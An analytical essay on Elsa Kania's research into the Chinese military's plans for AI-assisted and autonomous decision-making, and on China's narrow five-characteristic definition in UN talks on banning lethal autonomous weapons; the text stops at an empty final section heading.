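# Elsa Kania on China's military AI: delegating decisions to machines and ambiguity over autonomous weapons

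## Kania's work and the terms it uses

Elsa B. Kania is an American analyst of the Chinese military. Between 2017 and 2021 she published a series of studies on what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, wants from artificial intelligence. Her main question was whether the PLA would let machines make wartime decisions that officers make now. In 2018, after China told the United Nations that it wanted to ban the use of "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, she also asked whether that position would restrain the PLA at all.

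Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) reports that some PLA authors expect combat to become too fast for human minds, a point they call a "singularity" on the battlefield, and expect machines to take over many decisions when it does. But the PLA's leaders keep authority at the top and hesitate to trust even their own subordinates with it, so they may be reluctant to trust software either. China's diplomacy leaves both courses open. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) describes a government that says it supports a ban but defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In the same article, Kania thought it unlikely that the PLA would send fully autonomous weapons into battle, partly because the technology was still too brittle to be worth the risk.

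### The works, 2017 to 2021

Kania wrote her undergraduate thesis at Harvard on the PLA's thinking about information warfare, studied in Beijing, and reads Chinese, the language of nearly all her evidence. She first made her argument in public on 23 February 2017, as an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania 2017) is mostly an inventory of drones, service by service. It discusses AI only later, but it already makes her central claim that the PLA expected AI to change the character of war and meant to reorganise itself accordingly.

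The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Battlefield Singularity* on 28 November 2017. It is the fullest statement of Kania's case, and it shifts the focus from drones to command, meaning who or what makes decisions. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published her article on strategic ambiguity on 17 April 2018, four days after China's delegation called for a ban at the UN talks. On 7 June 2019, Kania testified to the same commission, this time on Chinese military innovation in AI.

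In April 2020 the Brookings Institution published Kania's next long paper, *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020), which covers weapons, arms sales and diplomacy. It is more guarded than her 2017 report, which held that the PLA could prove less averse than the US military to taking humans out of decisions. The Brookings paper found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined to do so than other armed forces. The two statements can both be true, since the first is about what might happen and the second is about what the evidence showed, but someone who reads only the first will think Kania's view is starker than it became.

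Her most academic treatment, "Artificial Intelligence in China's Revolution in Military Affairs", appeared online in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on 12 May 2021. *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021), an annotated list of her publications, describes it as testing the main theories of military innovation against the Chinese case. Kania said there that her understanding of the PLA's key concept had changed since she first wrote about it in February 2017, and that PLA authors use the term inconsistently.

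By then she had also been a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and was a doctoral candidate in government at Harvard. The Naval Institute Press was due to publish her book, *Fighting to Innovate*, in 2022. CNAS still listed her as an adjunct senior fellow in early 2025.

### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

The concept is paired with "informatized" warfare (信息化), the PLA's name for war built on information technology. Sensors, data links and command networks let a ship, an aircraft and a missile unit work from the same information. The PLA came late to this and struggled while the United States made networks the basis of its way of fighting. Kania found PLA officers anxious not to fall a "generational gap" behind again.

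PLA writers expect the next stage to be "intelligentized" warfare (智能化), in which AI is as integral as information technology is today. Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed the informatization department of the PLA's former General Staff, said the force would first digitise, then network its systems, then make them intelligent. A networked force collects far more data than its commanders can read, and Kania noted that PLA writers already called this a bottleneck. Intelligent software would relieve it by sorting and interpreting the data at machine speed. Having the software also recommend actions would be a small further step, but letting it take them would be a larger and more contested one.

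Kania translates 智能化 as "intelligentization", an awkward word. "Smart" is another possible translation, and the official English version of China's 2015 defence white paper uses it. She preferred "intelligentization" because *China Military Science*, a journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had used it, and because it preserves the parallel with "informatization". The two Chinese terms share an ending, much like "-ization", that marks them as successive stages of one process, and "smart warfare" would hide this link. The usage took a while to settle, and her February 2017 testimony uses both "intelligentized" and "intelligencized".

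PLA writers use "intelligentized" for both a whole era of war and a single device with some AI in it, so an "intelligentized" missile may just be one that recognises targets better than its predecessor. Chinese also distinguishes "automatic" (自动) from "autonomous" (自主), and military writers refer to "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons". Kania read this as a possible sign that they care more about how intelligently a weapon picks its target than about whether a human is involved. She also warned that their texts often blur the technical distinctions. Autonomy does not require machine learning, and a weapon that uses machine learning may still need a human order to act.

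In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, still treats intelligentization, the concept Kania studied, as the focus of China's military reforms.

### In, on and out of the loop

Kania described the human role in a decision using terms from American debates that PLA theorists had started to borrow. The terms distinguish three positions a human can have, which can be illustrated with a warship defending itself against cruise missiles. The ship's radar detects an incoming missile, and a computer judges whether it is a threat and selects an interceptor.

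With a human *in* the loop, the computer stops at that point and waits for an officer to check the track and approve the launch for each missile. With a human *on* the loop, the computer fires by itself while the officer watches and can order it to hold. With the human *out* of the loop, the officer only switches the system on, and it then finds, chooses and shoots at targets without supervision. The ship, radar and interceptor can be identical in all three cases. Only a setting and the rules for using it differ, so an outsider cannot tell from a photograph of the weapon which mode its owner intends to use.

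How much control an officer has depends on the time available to decide. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so a radar that detects it 20 kilometres out gives the officer a little over a minute. At three times the speed of sound, the officer has about twenty seconds. An officer can approve each launch against one slow missile, but probably not against a dozen fast ones. Supervision also becomes less effective, because an officer "on" the loop who has two seconds to object can rarely use that veto in practice. Air defence and ship-borne missile defence are already highly automated for this reason, and Kania expected more situations in which a human fully in the loop becomes a liability.

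She found the distinction between humans "in" and "on" the loop in PLA theoretical writing and even in a patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones. By 2018 she judged that the PLA felt less visceral unease than others about moving its people from "in" to "on", as long as it was sure of keeping control. In the Brookings paper, she forecast that the PLA would keep humans in the loop, or at least on it, in the near term for technical reasons. She would not say how long that would last. She thought it almost certain that Xi Jinping would stay in the loop for strategic decisions, above all the use of nuclear weapons, for the foreseeable future.

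### Chinese sources and their authority

Kania worked from open sources in Chinese: government plans, military newspapers and journals, academic articles, technical papers, patents and press reports. She also talked to PLA academics, including some at its National Defense University, and learned that instructors there knew the concept of intelligentization and a few had begun to teach it. These sources vary widely in how much they can prove.

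A speech by Xi ranks highest because he leads the Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. At the 19th Party Congress in October 2017, he urged the armed forces to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", which Kania took as authoritative guidance to pursue AI across the whole force. The phrase turned intelligentization from a subject that theorists discussed into a goal that every service had to show it was pursuing. But it gave little more than a direction, and did not settle which decisions a machine may take.

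China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, a national programme, calls for AI to support command decisions and for its use in defence equipment and "military deduction", which Kania explains as planning, simulation and war-gaming. The defence white paper of July 2019 states that intelligentized warfare is on the horizon. These documents show what the leadership has endorsed but do not set out a doctrine for fighting.

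Military textbooks come closer to doctrine. The Academy of Military Science, which formulates strategy and works directly for the Central Military Commission, issued an edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* in 2013 that anticipates "unmanned, intangible, silent" warfare. The National Defense University, which educates the PLA's officers, publishes a textbook under the same title. Such books reflect what an institution is willing to teach under its own name. Official publications also become outdated. In 2011, the PLA's official dictionary defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, but Kania cautioned that military thinking had moved on since then.

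An officer's signed article in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, carries less authority than any of these. It shows that its author holds a view and that the paper was willing to print it. The author's post also matters. Remarks on AI by Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and had influence over what the PLA researches, count for more than those of a college instructor. Kania wrote that she did not consider one article by an author at the Nanjing Army Command College official or entirely authoritative, though she gave some weight to the fact that similar views recurred elsewhere. This approach is reasonable, but officers who write about AI read one another and the same American documents, so they may not have reached similar views independently.

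Patents and technical papers are the weakest evidence of intentions, because they show that engineers are working on a problem but not whether the PLA will ever buy the result.

### What open sources cannot settle

Kania stated the limits of this evidence, often in her footnotes. In 2017 she wrote that the PLA did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI, and in 2020 that the Central Military Commission had yet to release one. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* likewise found no official guidance on intelligentized warfare and described the PLA's definitions as purposefully vague, though it counted thousands of commentaries, reports and articles by Chinese strategists and defence academics. No published text is therefore more authoritative than the rest on human control, although a secret strategy may exist.

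In a note to her 2017 report, Kania wrote that her use of "the PLA" did not imply a unified view within it. She expected technical officers and operational commanders to differ in their understanding of AI and their hopes for it. She also suspected that the services might invoke intelligentization to compete for funding. An article predicting a revolution in warfare can therefore be a forecast, a bid for funding, or both.

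Individual reports could also be unreliable. Chinese state media may publicise a weapon to mislead, and some programmes leave no public trace. When Chinese papers on using drones to guide anti-ship missiles became scarcer, Kania suggested in her first testimony that the work might have moved from concept to practice, but the papers would also have become scarcer if the PLA had dropped the idea. She was careful with thin evidence, though, and told readers that she had seen only one source for an expert group on intelligent unmanned systems under the Central Military Commission.

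Later researchers have met the same obstacle. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, February 2024 testimony from her own think tank, CNAS, described China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy". Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces.

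## What Chinese officers wrote about giving decisions to machines

### From the Go board to the command post

*AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) begins its account of the PLA's plans for AI with two victories by AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the leading Chinese player, at Wuzhen in eastern China. Go (*weiqi* in Chinese) has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and many players had thought a machine victory was years away.

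The PLA has little recent combat experience and usually studies other countries' wars, but Kania found that it drew its lesson about AI from Lee Sedol's Go match against AlphaGo. Less than three weeks after the last game, *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and what it meant for military command. The participants came from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. Kania relied on this one summary for two of her central claims, that the PLA expected a shift to intelligentized warfare and that it feared another generational gap.

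In January 2017, Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, asked in an article whether AI would command future wars. That June, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao wrote in *PLA Daily* that a Go board was like a battlefield and the player like a commander facing a mighty army. If the comparison holds, a program that beats every human at Go might also plan better than a general. According to Kania, influential PLA strategists thought the Go program AlphaGo had proved that AI could play an integral part in wartime decisions, and perhaps surpass the human mind at making them.

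Go is a poor model of war. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn each time who won. A commander sees only part of the enemy's force, some of it decoys, and can't replay the war. Kania pointed out that the PLA might struggle even to gather useful training data on its own forces and its likely opponents. But PLA theorists were receptive to the comparison. They treat war as a science, hold that "technology determines tactics", and derive concepts from simulations and war games, which are much closer to Go than war is. Some officers were less enthusiastic. Li Renbo and Huang Jin wrote in September 2017 that AI was not "all powerful" and that the PLA should apply it where real military needs called for it.

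A separate argument for delegating decisions to machines is about speed. PLA writers often use the "OODA loop" of the American colonel John Boyd, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster acts before its opponent has caught up. Suppose the sensors, software and weapon together take ten seconds, and an officer takes thirty to approve the shot. Dropping the approval saves thirty seconds, while halving the machines' time saves only five. Once one side drops it, the other is under pressure to do the same. This argument requires the machine to be fast and good enough, not wiser than the officer, so it holds even if AlphaGo proved nothing about military command.

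### The singularity and its source

In Kania's account, the end point of this argument is a "singularity" (奇点) at which commanders would move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Intelligent machines would do most of the fighting, while humans planned, administered and commanded.

All three notes to that passage cite the same article, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. It appeared on China Military Online, a PLA news site, on 18 March 2016, three days after Lee's last game and before the workshop summary came out. In her executive summary, Kania attributed the idea to "certain PLA thinkers" but again cited only Chen. The most famous idea in her work and the title of the report therefore rest on this one early reaction to AlphaGo.

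The report's wording on the human role also varies. In the passage based on Chen, humans end up *on* the loop, where they can still intervene. In the executive summary, the sentence after the one on the singularity says the PLA may be less averse to taking humans *out of* the loop. Kania later wrote that some in the PLA recognised that future warfare could require this, but the only note to that sentence is a caveat that the PLA probably had no consensus on the matter.

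Other writings give Chen's premise some support. Kania cited a July 2016 article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya on the challenges to military command as evidence that speed in decisions is growing more important. It appeared in *China Military Science*, a journal that carries more weight than a news site. Kania later wrote that Chen's view recurred in other reasonably authoritative writings, and her notes went on to cite two articles in *PLA Daily*. One, from March 2018, deals with how to win intelligentized operations. The other, by Chen Dongheng and Dong Julin in May 2019, discusses the "dialectical relationships" in military AI, a Marxist phrase for opposed considerations that planners must balance.

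These articles show that the discussion continued after the excitement over AlphaGo had faded. They add little authority because both are newspaper pieces published after Xi had told the whole force to speed up intelligentization, when an officer risked nothing by taking up the theme. The sources show only that Chen stated the idea sharply, that several others shared his premise about speed, and that no document that binds the PLA adopted his conclusion.

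### Distrust of officers, distrust of software

Kania contrasted these forecasts with the PLA's command culture. Better communications strengthened the habit of keeping authority at the top, because they let senior commanders practise "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥), in which a headquarters bypasses intermediate levels and directly commands a unit or even a weapon. Kania thought the practice might reflect bureaucratic immaturity and distrust of subordinates.

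A commander who distrusts subordinates may like machines because software does not tire, panic or improvise, and it applies the rule headquarters approved the same way in every unit. Kania thought AI could appeal to the PLA as a way around its personnel problems. She cited Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, an army commander in the Northern Theater Command, who wanted to use big data to make command more "scientific" and reduce the fog of war.

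The same commander has good reasons to distrust the machine. Letting a program choose when to fire is also delegation, and nobody can question or discipline a program. Unlike a lieutenant's mistake, which affects one platoon, a fault in shared software appears everywhere the software runs. Automated systems also often need more skilled operators, though a shortage of skilled people was part of the reason they were attractive.

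The Party relies on political education to keep officers loyal, and Kania argued that the PLA would find AI harder to adopt if the technology seemed to pose any risk to the Party's authority. She recalled that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party, calling it "corrupt and incompetent" in one comment.

The culture Kania described suggests heavy use of AI in command posts and caution about autonomy in the field. Software at headquarters that lets a general see more and direct more units suits a force that likes to micromanage, while a drone that picks its own targets beyond radio range reduces the general's control. That caution would be harder to maintain in a war, when jamming could force a commander to choose between a weapon that acts without human direction and one that doesn't act at all.

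Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was more confident. He predicted that authoritarian states would drift towards full automation because they do not trust their people. His prediction overlooks that rulers who fear losing control of a colonel may also fear losing control of a program. Soviet history also fits his prediction poorly. Kania (2019) noted in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* that, although accounts vary, the Soviet Union explored a fully automatic nuclear counterstrike system, the "Dead Hand", but deployed Perimetr, which kept a human in the loop.

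Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the military's science and technology chief and more senior than Chen, also saw a role for humans. He expected "human-machine hybrid" intelligence to be the highest form of future intelligence. Kania gave this as one reason to doubt that the PLA would soon seek full autonomy. The reason is fair but not strong, because the term is vague. Kania noted that PLA writers had mostly adapted such terms from American texts without defining them clearly. "Hybrid" could also describe one officer loosely supervising fifty drones.

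Kania worded her conclusion differently from year to year.

| Year | What Kania concluded | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The PLA could prove less averse to taking humans out of the loop, but was unlikely to move soon to full autonomy | Some officers discussed it openly; the PLA centralises control and values combining human and machine |
| 2018 | The PLA was unlikely to send fully autonomous weapons into battle | Brittle technology, among other reasons |
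| 2019 | There was not enough evidence that the PLA would take humans out entirely | State of the evidence |
| 2020 | There was no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined to do so than other armed forces | State of the evidence |
| 2021 | The PLA's approach to new technology was likely to differ from the American one | Strategic culture, organisation and operational needs |

The body of the 2017 report already contained the later caution, including the judgement that full autonomy was not imminent. The executive summary includes the sentence about the PLA being less averse but omits that judgement.

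### Advice, firing and nuclear launch

"Decision-making" covers acts as different as choosing a route for a brigade, firing at an aircraft and launching a nuclear missile. Chinese sources are much more informative about some of these than others.

The sources are most informative about using AI to advise commanders. In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, which helps run joint operations, wrote in the Party journal *Seeking Truth* that AI had "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. This was an official statement of what the department wanted. Kania found that PLA thinkers also closely studied Deep Green, a 2000s project by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to build software that would generate possible courses of action for a commander, predict how each might turn out and help compare them. By 2019 Kania could cite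 credible reports that the PLA Navy would give its nuclear submarines an AI system to reduce the commanding officer's mental load.

None of this lets a machine give an order. But an officer who has a minute to choose and can't check the program's reasoning will tend to accept its recommendation, so advice can gradually become decision. Still, a force may buy a lot of decision-support software and never let software fire a weapon, so the purchases are not evidence that it has delegated that decision.

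Chinese officers have written less about letting machines decide when to fire, mostly in forecasts like Chen's and general statements about speed. A forecast that combat will become too fast for humans to react gives a battery commander no guidance on whether to switch a launcher to automatic, and the PLA has published no rule for that decision.

The PLA has held authority most tightly over nuclear weapons. Kania found that the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, answers directly to the Central Military Commission rather than to the regional commands. According to the most recent assessments she had seen, it kept its warheads in secure central stores, apart from the missiles. She thought the leadership was relatively unlikely to delegate launch authority, and saw no unambiguous evidence that the PLA had put AI into its nuclear command system or would do so soon.

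Kania was concerned with the warning that comes before a launch order. She wrote that Chinese strategists worried more about missing a real attack (a false negative) than about a false alarm (a false positive), because China's early warning was weak and its arsenal was small enough for a surprise strike to cripple it. They also had less experience of false alarms than the Americans and Russians. AI that sifts satellite and radar data could reassure them, which would be stabilising, but it could also raise false alarms because there is so little real data to train it on.

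The risk grows if China moves to "launch on warning", firing back after it detects incoming missiles but before they land. The National Defense University's 2015 strategy textbook called for the missile force to always be in a "state of high alert", and Kania thought the PLA's new emphasis on "rapid reaction" might imply such a shift, though she could not confirm it. Under that policy, the leader would have only minutes to decide whether to fire. He would still give the order himself, but a computer's assessment that an attack was under way would strongly influence his decision.

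New submarines and bombers complicate central control further. A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, so Kania expected the navy's growing missile fleet to raise questions about delegating decisions to a captain that the Rocket Force had never faced. The habit of central control makes those questions difficult, and it would make delegating to a program even harder.

### How others read the same texts

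CNAS presented the 2017 report as a study of competition. In his preface, Paul Scharre, who directed its technology programme, recommended the report to readers "concerned about maintaining U.S. strategic advantage" and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. That framing makes the singularity look like a Chinese plan to get ahead, and makes the pages on command culture easy to skip.

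Dahm (2020) found in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese officers also cited Putin's line, together with American reports and commissions, as signs of a contest that they believed China was losing to the United States and Russia. This supports Kania's account of the PLA's fear of falling behind. It is also a reason to discount the grander predictions, since officers who think their side is behind have a strong incentive to stress how much AI will matter.

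In a 2020 CSET study, Ryan Fedasiuk argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and that sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". He therefore turned to what officers and others in the defence field write. This is a useful correction to Kania's ranking of sources by authority, because a signed article by an engineer may reveal more about what the PLA is working on than a speech by Xi does. It helps less with delegation, because an engineer who describes a drone that fires by itself has no authority to permit it to do so.

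In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, written for CNA (an American research organisation unrelated to CNAS), Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) studied articles by Chinese writers. Like Kania, they described a PLA that imagined a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. But they found that the PLA had not reached an official consensus on AI's basic attributes, and without one it could not write operational doctrine. Their findings support her account of the direction of Chinese thinking but weaken any claim that the PLA had settled on a way to fight.

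Some of the study's other findings also bear on delegation. Chinese writers expected AI to carry war into outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions, according to CNA's published summary (2021). Humans cannot easily operate there, so machines might have to act alone even if the fighting were slow. The writers also expected each side to corrupt the other's data and algorithms and deny it computing power, which gives an army reason to worry about relying on its own software.

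Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found some extravagant claims in this literature, including one author's view that *Star Wars* would "become a reality". They judged the theorists' writings not authoritative but found that the theorists had settled on several themes. Kania gave Chen's writing similar weight. Bassler and Noon left open whether China was near a real military revolution or was following the path of the US military after the Cold War.

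Since then the concept has become more prominent in official policy. According to CSET's study of the obstacles to Chinese military AI, China used its Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 to tell the armed forces to speed up the "integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". These began as successive stages, but under the plan the PLA is working on all three at once. The PLA is still mechanising some of its units, so it is not about to hand all its fighting to machines.

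*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) went further and identified a "decisive doctrinal turn" in the National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*. In Mayer's reading, the book makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and treats AI and autonomy as essential to China's strategy. That confirms Kania's early judgement that the idea would matter, and it is much better evidence than a news article published the week of a Go match. However, "doctrinal" is a strong word for a textbook, and CSET had still found no official guidance in 2024.

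## What China told the United Nations about banning autonomous weapons

### From blinding lasers to a ban on use

States discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms its members consider needlessly cruel or indiscriminate. Members add rules through protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. The talks concern "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), roughly weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. States have never agreed on an exact definition, and China's position depends on the definition it proposed.

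In the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (December 2016), China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and wrote that they could not weigh military gain against civilian harm. It also expected them to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. It considered national reviews of new weapons inadequate because they varied between states and were not binding. But China also dismissed as vague the phrase "meaningful human control", which many supporters of a treaty wanted at its centre.

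China's next paper, in April 2018, did not repeat its support for a protocol. Kania found that China asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and warned against prejudging any outcome in a way that might impede AI development. The paper also listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons systems. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation told the UN meeting that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

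The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of groups seeking a ban, welcomed China that day as a new supporter, along with Austria, Colombia and Djibouti, which brought its list from 22 states to 26. The campaign also reported that the Chinese delegation had stressed that the ban would cover only the use of these weapons. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones.

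Kania opened her article with these two announcements side by side. They are awkward together but do not contradict each other, because a country can promise not to use a weapon and still develop it. The limit to use was not new. China's 2016 paper had already referred to the "use" of LAWS, and the laser protocol it took as a model prohibits using and transferring blinding lasers but not developing them. The important addition in 2018 was the list of characteristics.

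### The five characteristics

Suppose a crew sends an attack drone to search a stretch of road. The drone picks a target and strikes it without human approval. It can tell a tank from a bus, its software does not change in flight, and the crew can recall it until it strikes.

| Characteristic in China's 2018 list | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: enough explosive, and the means, to kill | Yes |
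| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the whole task | Arguable: nobody approves the target, but the crew can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | No: the crew can recall it |
| Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No: it tells tanks from buses |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No: its software is fixed |

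Whether the drone escapes the ban depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics or only some. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes the 2018 list and treats all five as essential. Kania read the list the same way. China confirmed this reading in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed to prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The paper introduced the list with "include but not limited to", which might let China require further characteristics.

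The drone therefore falls outside the ban for at least three reasons, any one of which would be enough. It has a recall link, it discriminates between targets, and its software is fixed, so it does not evolve. Even if it had no recall link and attacked every vehicle on the road, including buses, it would still fall outside the ban because its software is fixed.

The laws of war already forbid using that last version, because they require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Kania made this point about the fourth characteristic in 2020. She added that no military seemed interested in a weapon its own operators could not stop, and that the enemy could corrupt what a weapon learned during battle. A ban on China's terms would mostly prohibit weapons that were already illegal to use and that armies had good reasons not to want.

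In 2016, China argued that LAWS were dangerous because they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. By 2018, the list had made indiscriminate killing part of the definition of LAWS, so a weapon would no longer qualify once its sensors and software could reliably tell the two apart.

Lethality is hard to use as a test. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that it usually depends on how people use a thing, since even a household hammer can kill, and that a definition should be based on what a weapon's designers intended. China's wording avoids part of this problem by referring to the explosive a weapon carries. But at the talks in 2022, China also asked for weapons aimed at equipment to be separated from weapons aimed at people. That distinction is hard to apply because a drone built to destroy radars can easily kill the soldiers operating them.

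The PLA dictionary's 2011 definition of an "AI weapon" is much broader and describes the drone well. The US Defense Department would also call the drone autonomous, because its directive covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon on China's UN list kills regardless of target, so an AI weapon that distinguished its targets, as the PLA dictionary describes, could hardly fall under the ban. But the dictionary predates the UN talks and explains a term without setting policy, so the mismatch does not prove that anyone drafted the UN list to protect Chinese weapons.

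### Kania's case for strategic ambiguity

Kania concluded that China was keeping its options open. She called this "strategic ambiguity" and wrote of an "apparent preference for optionality". China could take credit for supporting a ban while the PLA went on building highly autonomous weapons. The narrow definition might also help the PLA, because a treaty that outlawed only an extreme kind of weapon would implicitly legitimise the rest.

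Kania's proposed motive was "legal warfare" (法律战), the PLA's concept of using law to constrain and discredit an opponent. PLA writers on the subject advocate seizing "legal principle superiority" and using law to restrict an adversary while avoiding restriction in return. Kania suggested that China might be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces must pay more attention to public opinion. A campaign against "killer robots" can embarrass the Pentagon in Congress and the press, while the PLA faces nothing comparable.

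China's record on other treaties only partly supported Kania's view. She cited research by the political scientist Iain Johnston showing that China after Mao had sometimes accepted arms control agreements that constrained it. She found a worse precedent in cyber security, where China reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group in 2017, and where it called for cooperation while the PLA built up its ability to launch cyberattacks.

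The definition is strong evidence for the first part of her argument, because anyone can check which weapons it leaves out. The concept of legal warfare is weaker evidence, because her 2018 article quotes no Chinese text that applies it to autonomous weapons, and it fits almost any position. If China had opposed a ban outright, an analyst could have called that legal warfare too. Kania was careful to write only that China "might be" strategically ambiguous and that its aim "may be" to exert pressure.

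In 2020 Kania hedged less. She called China's definition "convoluted enough" to exclude the weapons that most militaries, including the PLA, were developing, and said that China's approach to international law could be described as legal warfare. China had repeated its call in October 2019, when its delegation told the UN General Assembly's arms control debate that a binding instrument was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines". Kania noted that China's delegation to the expert talks had still not clarified its position.

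### Other explanations

China's definition of autonomous weapons is unlikely to be accidental, since it suits the PLA and has lasted seven years. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, found that China still required all five characteristics in the 2025 talks. Poor coordination between diplomats and soldiers doesn't explain this well, though it could explain the awkward date of the air force's contest announcement and the gap between the dictionary and the UN list. Kania allowed for "daylight" between the diplomacy and the military's approach, and the air force may not have checked the timetable in Geneva before it announced the contest.

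Ordinary bargaining explains more of China's position. States that make weapons usually try to define a treaty's subject so that it excludes what they already have. Bode and colleagues describe how the United States wanted to keep the remotely piloted aircraft it was using in the Middle East out of the discussion, and later defended "appropriate" human judgement as a flexible standard. Russia argued that existing systems with high levels of autonomy did not belong in the debate. China's list likewise excludes weapons it already has. Unlike the United States and Russia, China also claimed to support a ban, which was the popular position at the time. According to Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, most states at the talks already favoured a legally binding instrument by November 2017.

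China's concern may also be sincere but narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) found "many shades of grey" in the Chinese position in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*. The Chinese delegates they interviewed did not consider the definition narrow. They thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post that quotes these interviews, describes a government that favours autonomous weapons and opposes "literal Terminators".

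Other evidence suggests that the fear is real, though delegates have an obvious interest in defending their own definition. Bode and colleagues found that China worried mainly about more advanced states using such weapons to start wars or "pursue hegemony", and they thought a ban might appeal to China as a way to hold the United States back. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that studies the dangers of AI, quotes a Chinese call to prevent "autonomous machine killing" and to keep a "stop button" in human hands; the lack of such a button is the third characteristic on China's list.

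A government can fear American weapons and still want freedom for its own, so Kania's reading could be right even if China was sincere. China's behaviour suggests the fear was not urgent. Bode and colleagues, who attended the talks, saw no clear sense of urgency from the Chinese delegation about a binding instrument, and they found no public Chinese law against developing autonomous weapons. Bargaining and a real but limited fear together explain the record at least as well as a plan to exploit the law, and require fewer assumptions about what Chinese leaders intended.

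### Narrow on the ban, vague on the rest

"Ambiguous" is a poor description of the five characteristics taken together. Bode and colleagues credit the list with "conceptual clarity" but object that it sets the threshold for regulation extremely high. The drone on the road falls outside it under any reasonable interpretation. Two of the items need better definitions, as China conceded in 2022 when it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". It is unclear, for example, whether software that retains data from earlier flights counts as learning. But the other items would still exclude most weapons.

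Kania's term "ambiguity" fits two other parts of China's position better than it fits the narrowness of the proposed ban. China has been unclear about when it wants a treaty. It backed one in 2016, left it out of its April 2018 paper, and then called for one within days. It has also been unclear about how much human control weapons outside the ban would need. Kania's other term, "optionality", covers both the narrowness and the vagueness, since each leaves the PLA free to choose later.

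Other researchers mostly share her doubts but differ in emphasis. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, come closest to her view. They identify three principles in official, military and academic Chinese sources: ethics based on national sovereignty, human control led by the Party, and a "strategic use of ambiguity". They also found that Chinese authors actively debate the ethics of military AI, which makes it hard to dismiss the whole discussion as a show for foreigners. Mako criticizes the narrowness, which he calls "undeniably comfortable" for Beijing.

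The ban campaigners had less reason to question China's motives. In its report on the April 2018 meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted China among the 26 states that supported its call for a ban, and China's support was valuable because it is a permanent member of the Security Council. But the campaign wanted a treaty on all fully autonomous weapons, and China's list would have left most of them legal.

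### China's papers and votes since 2021

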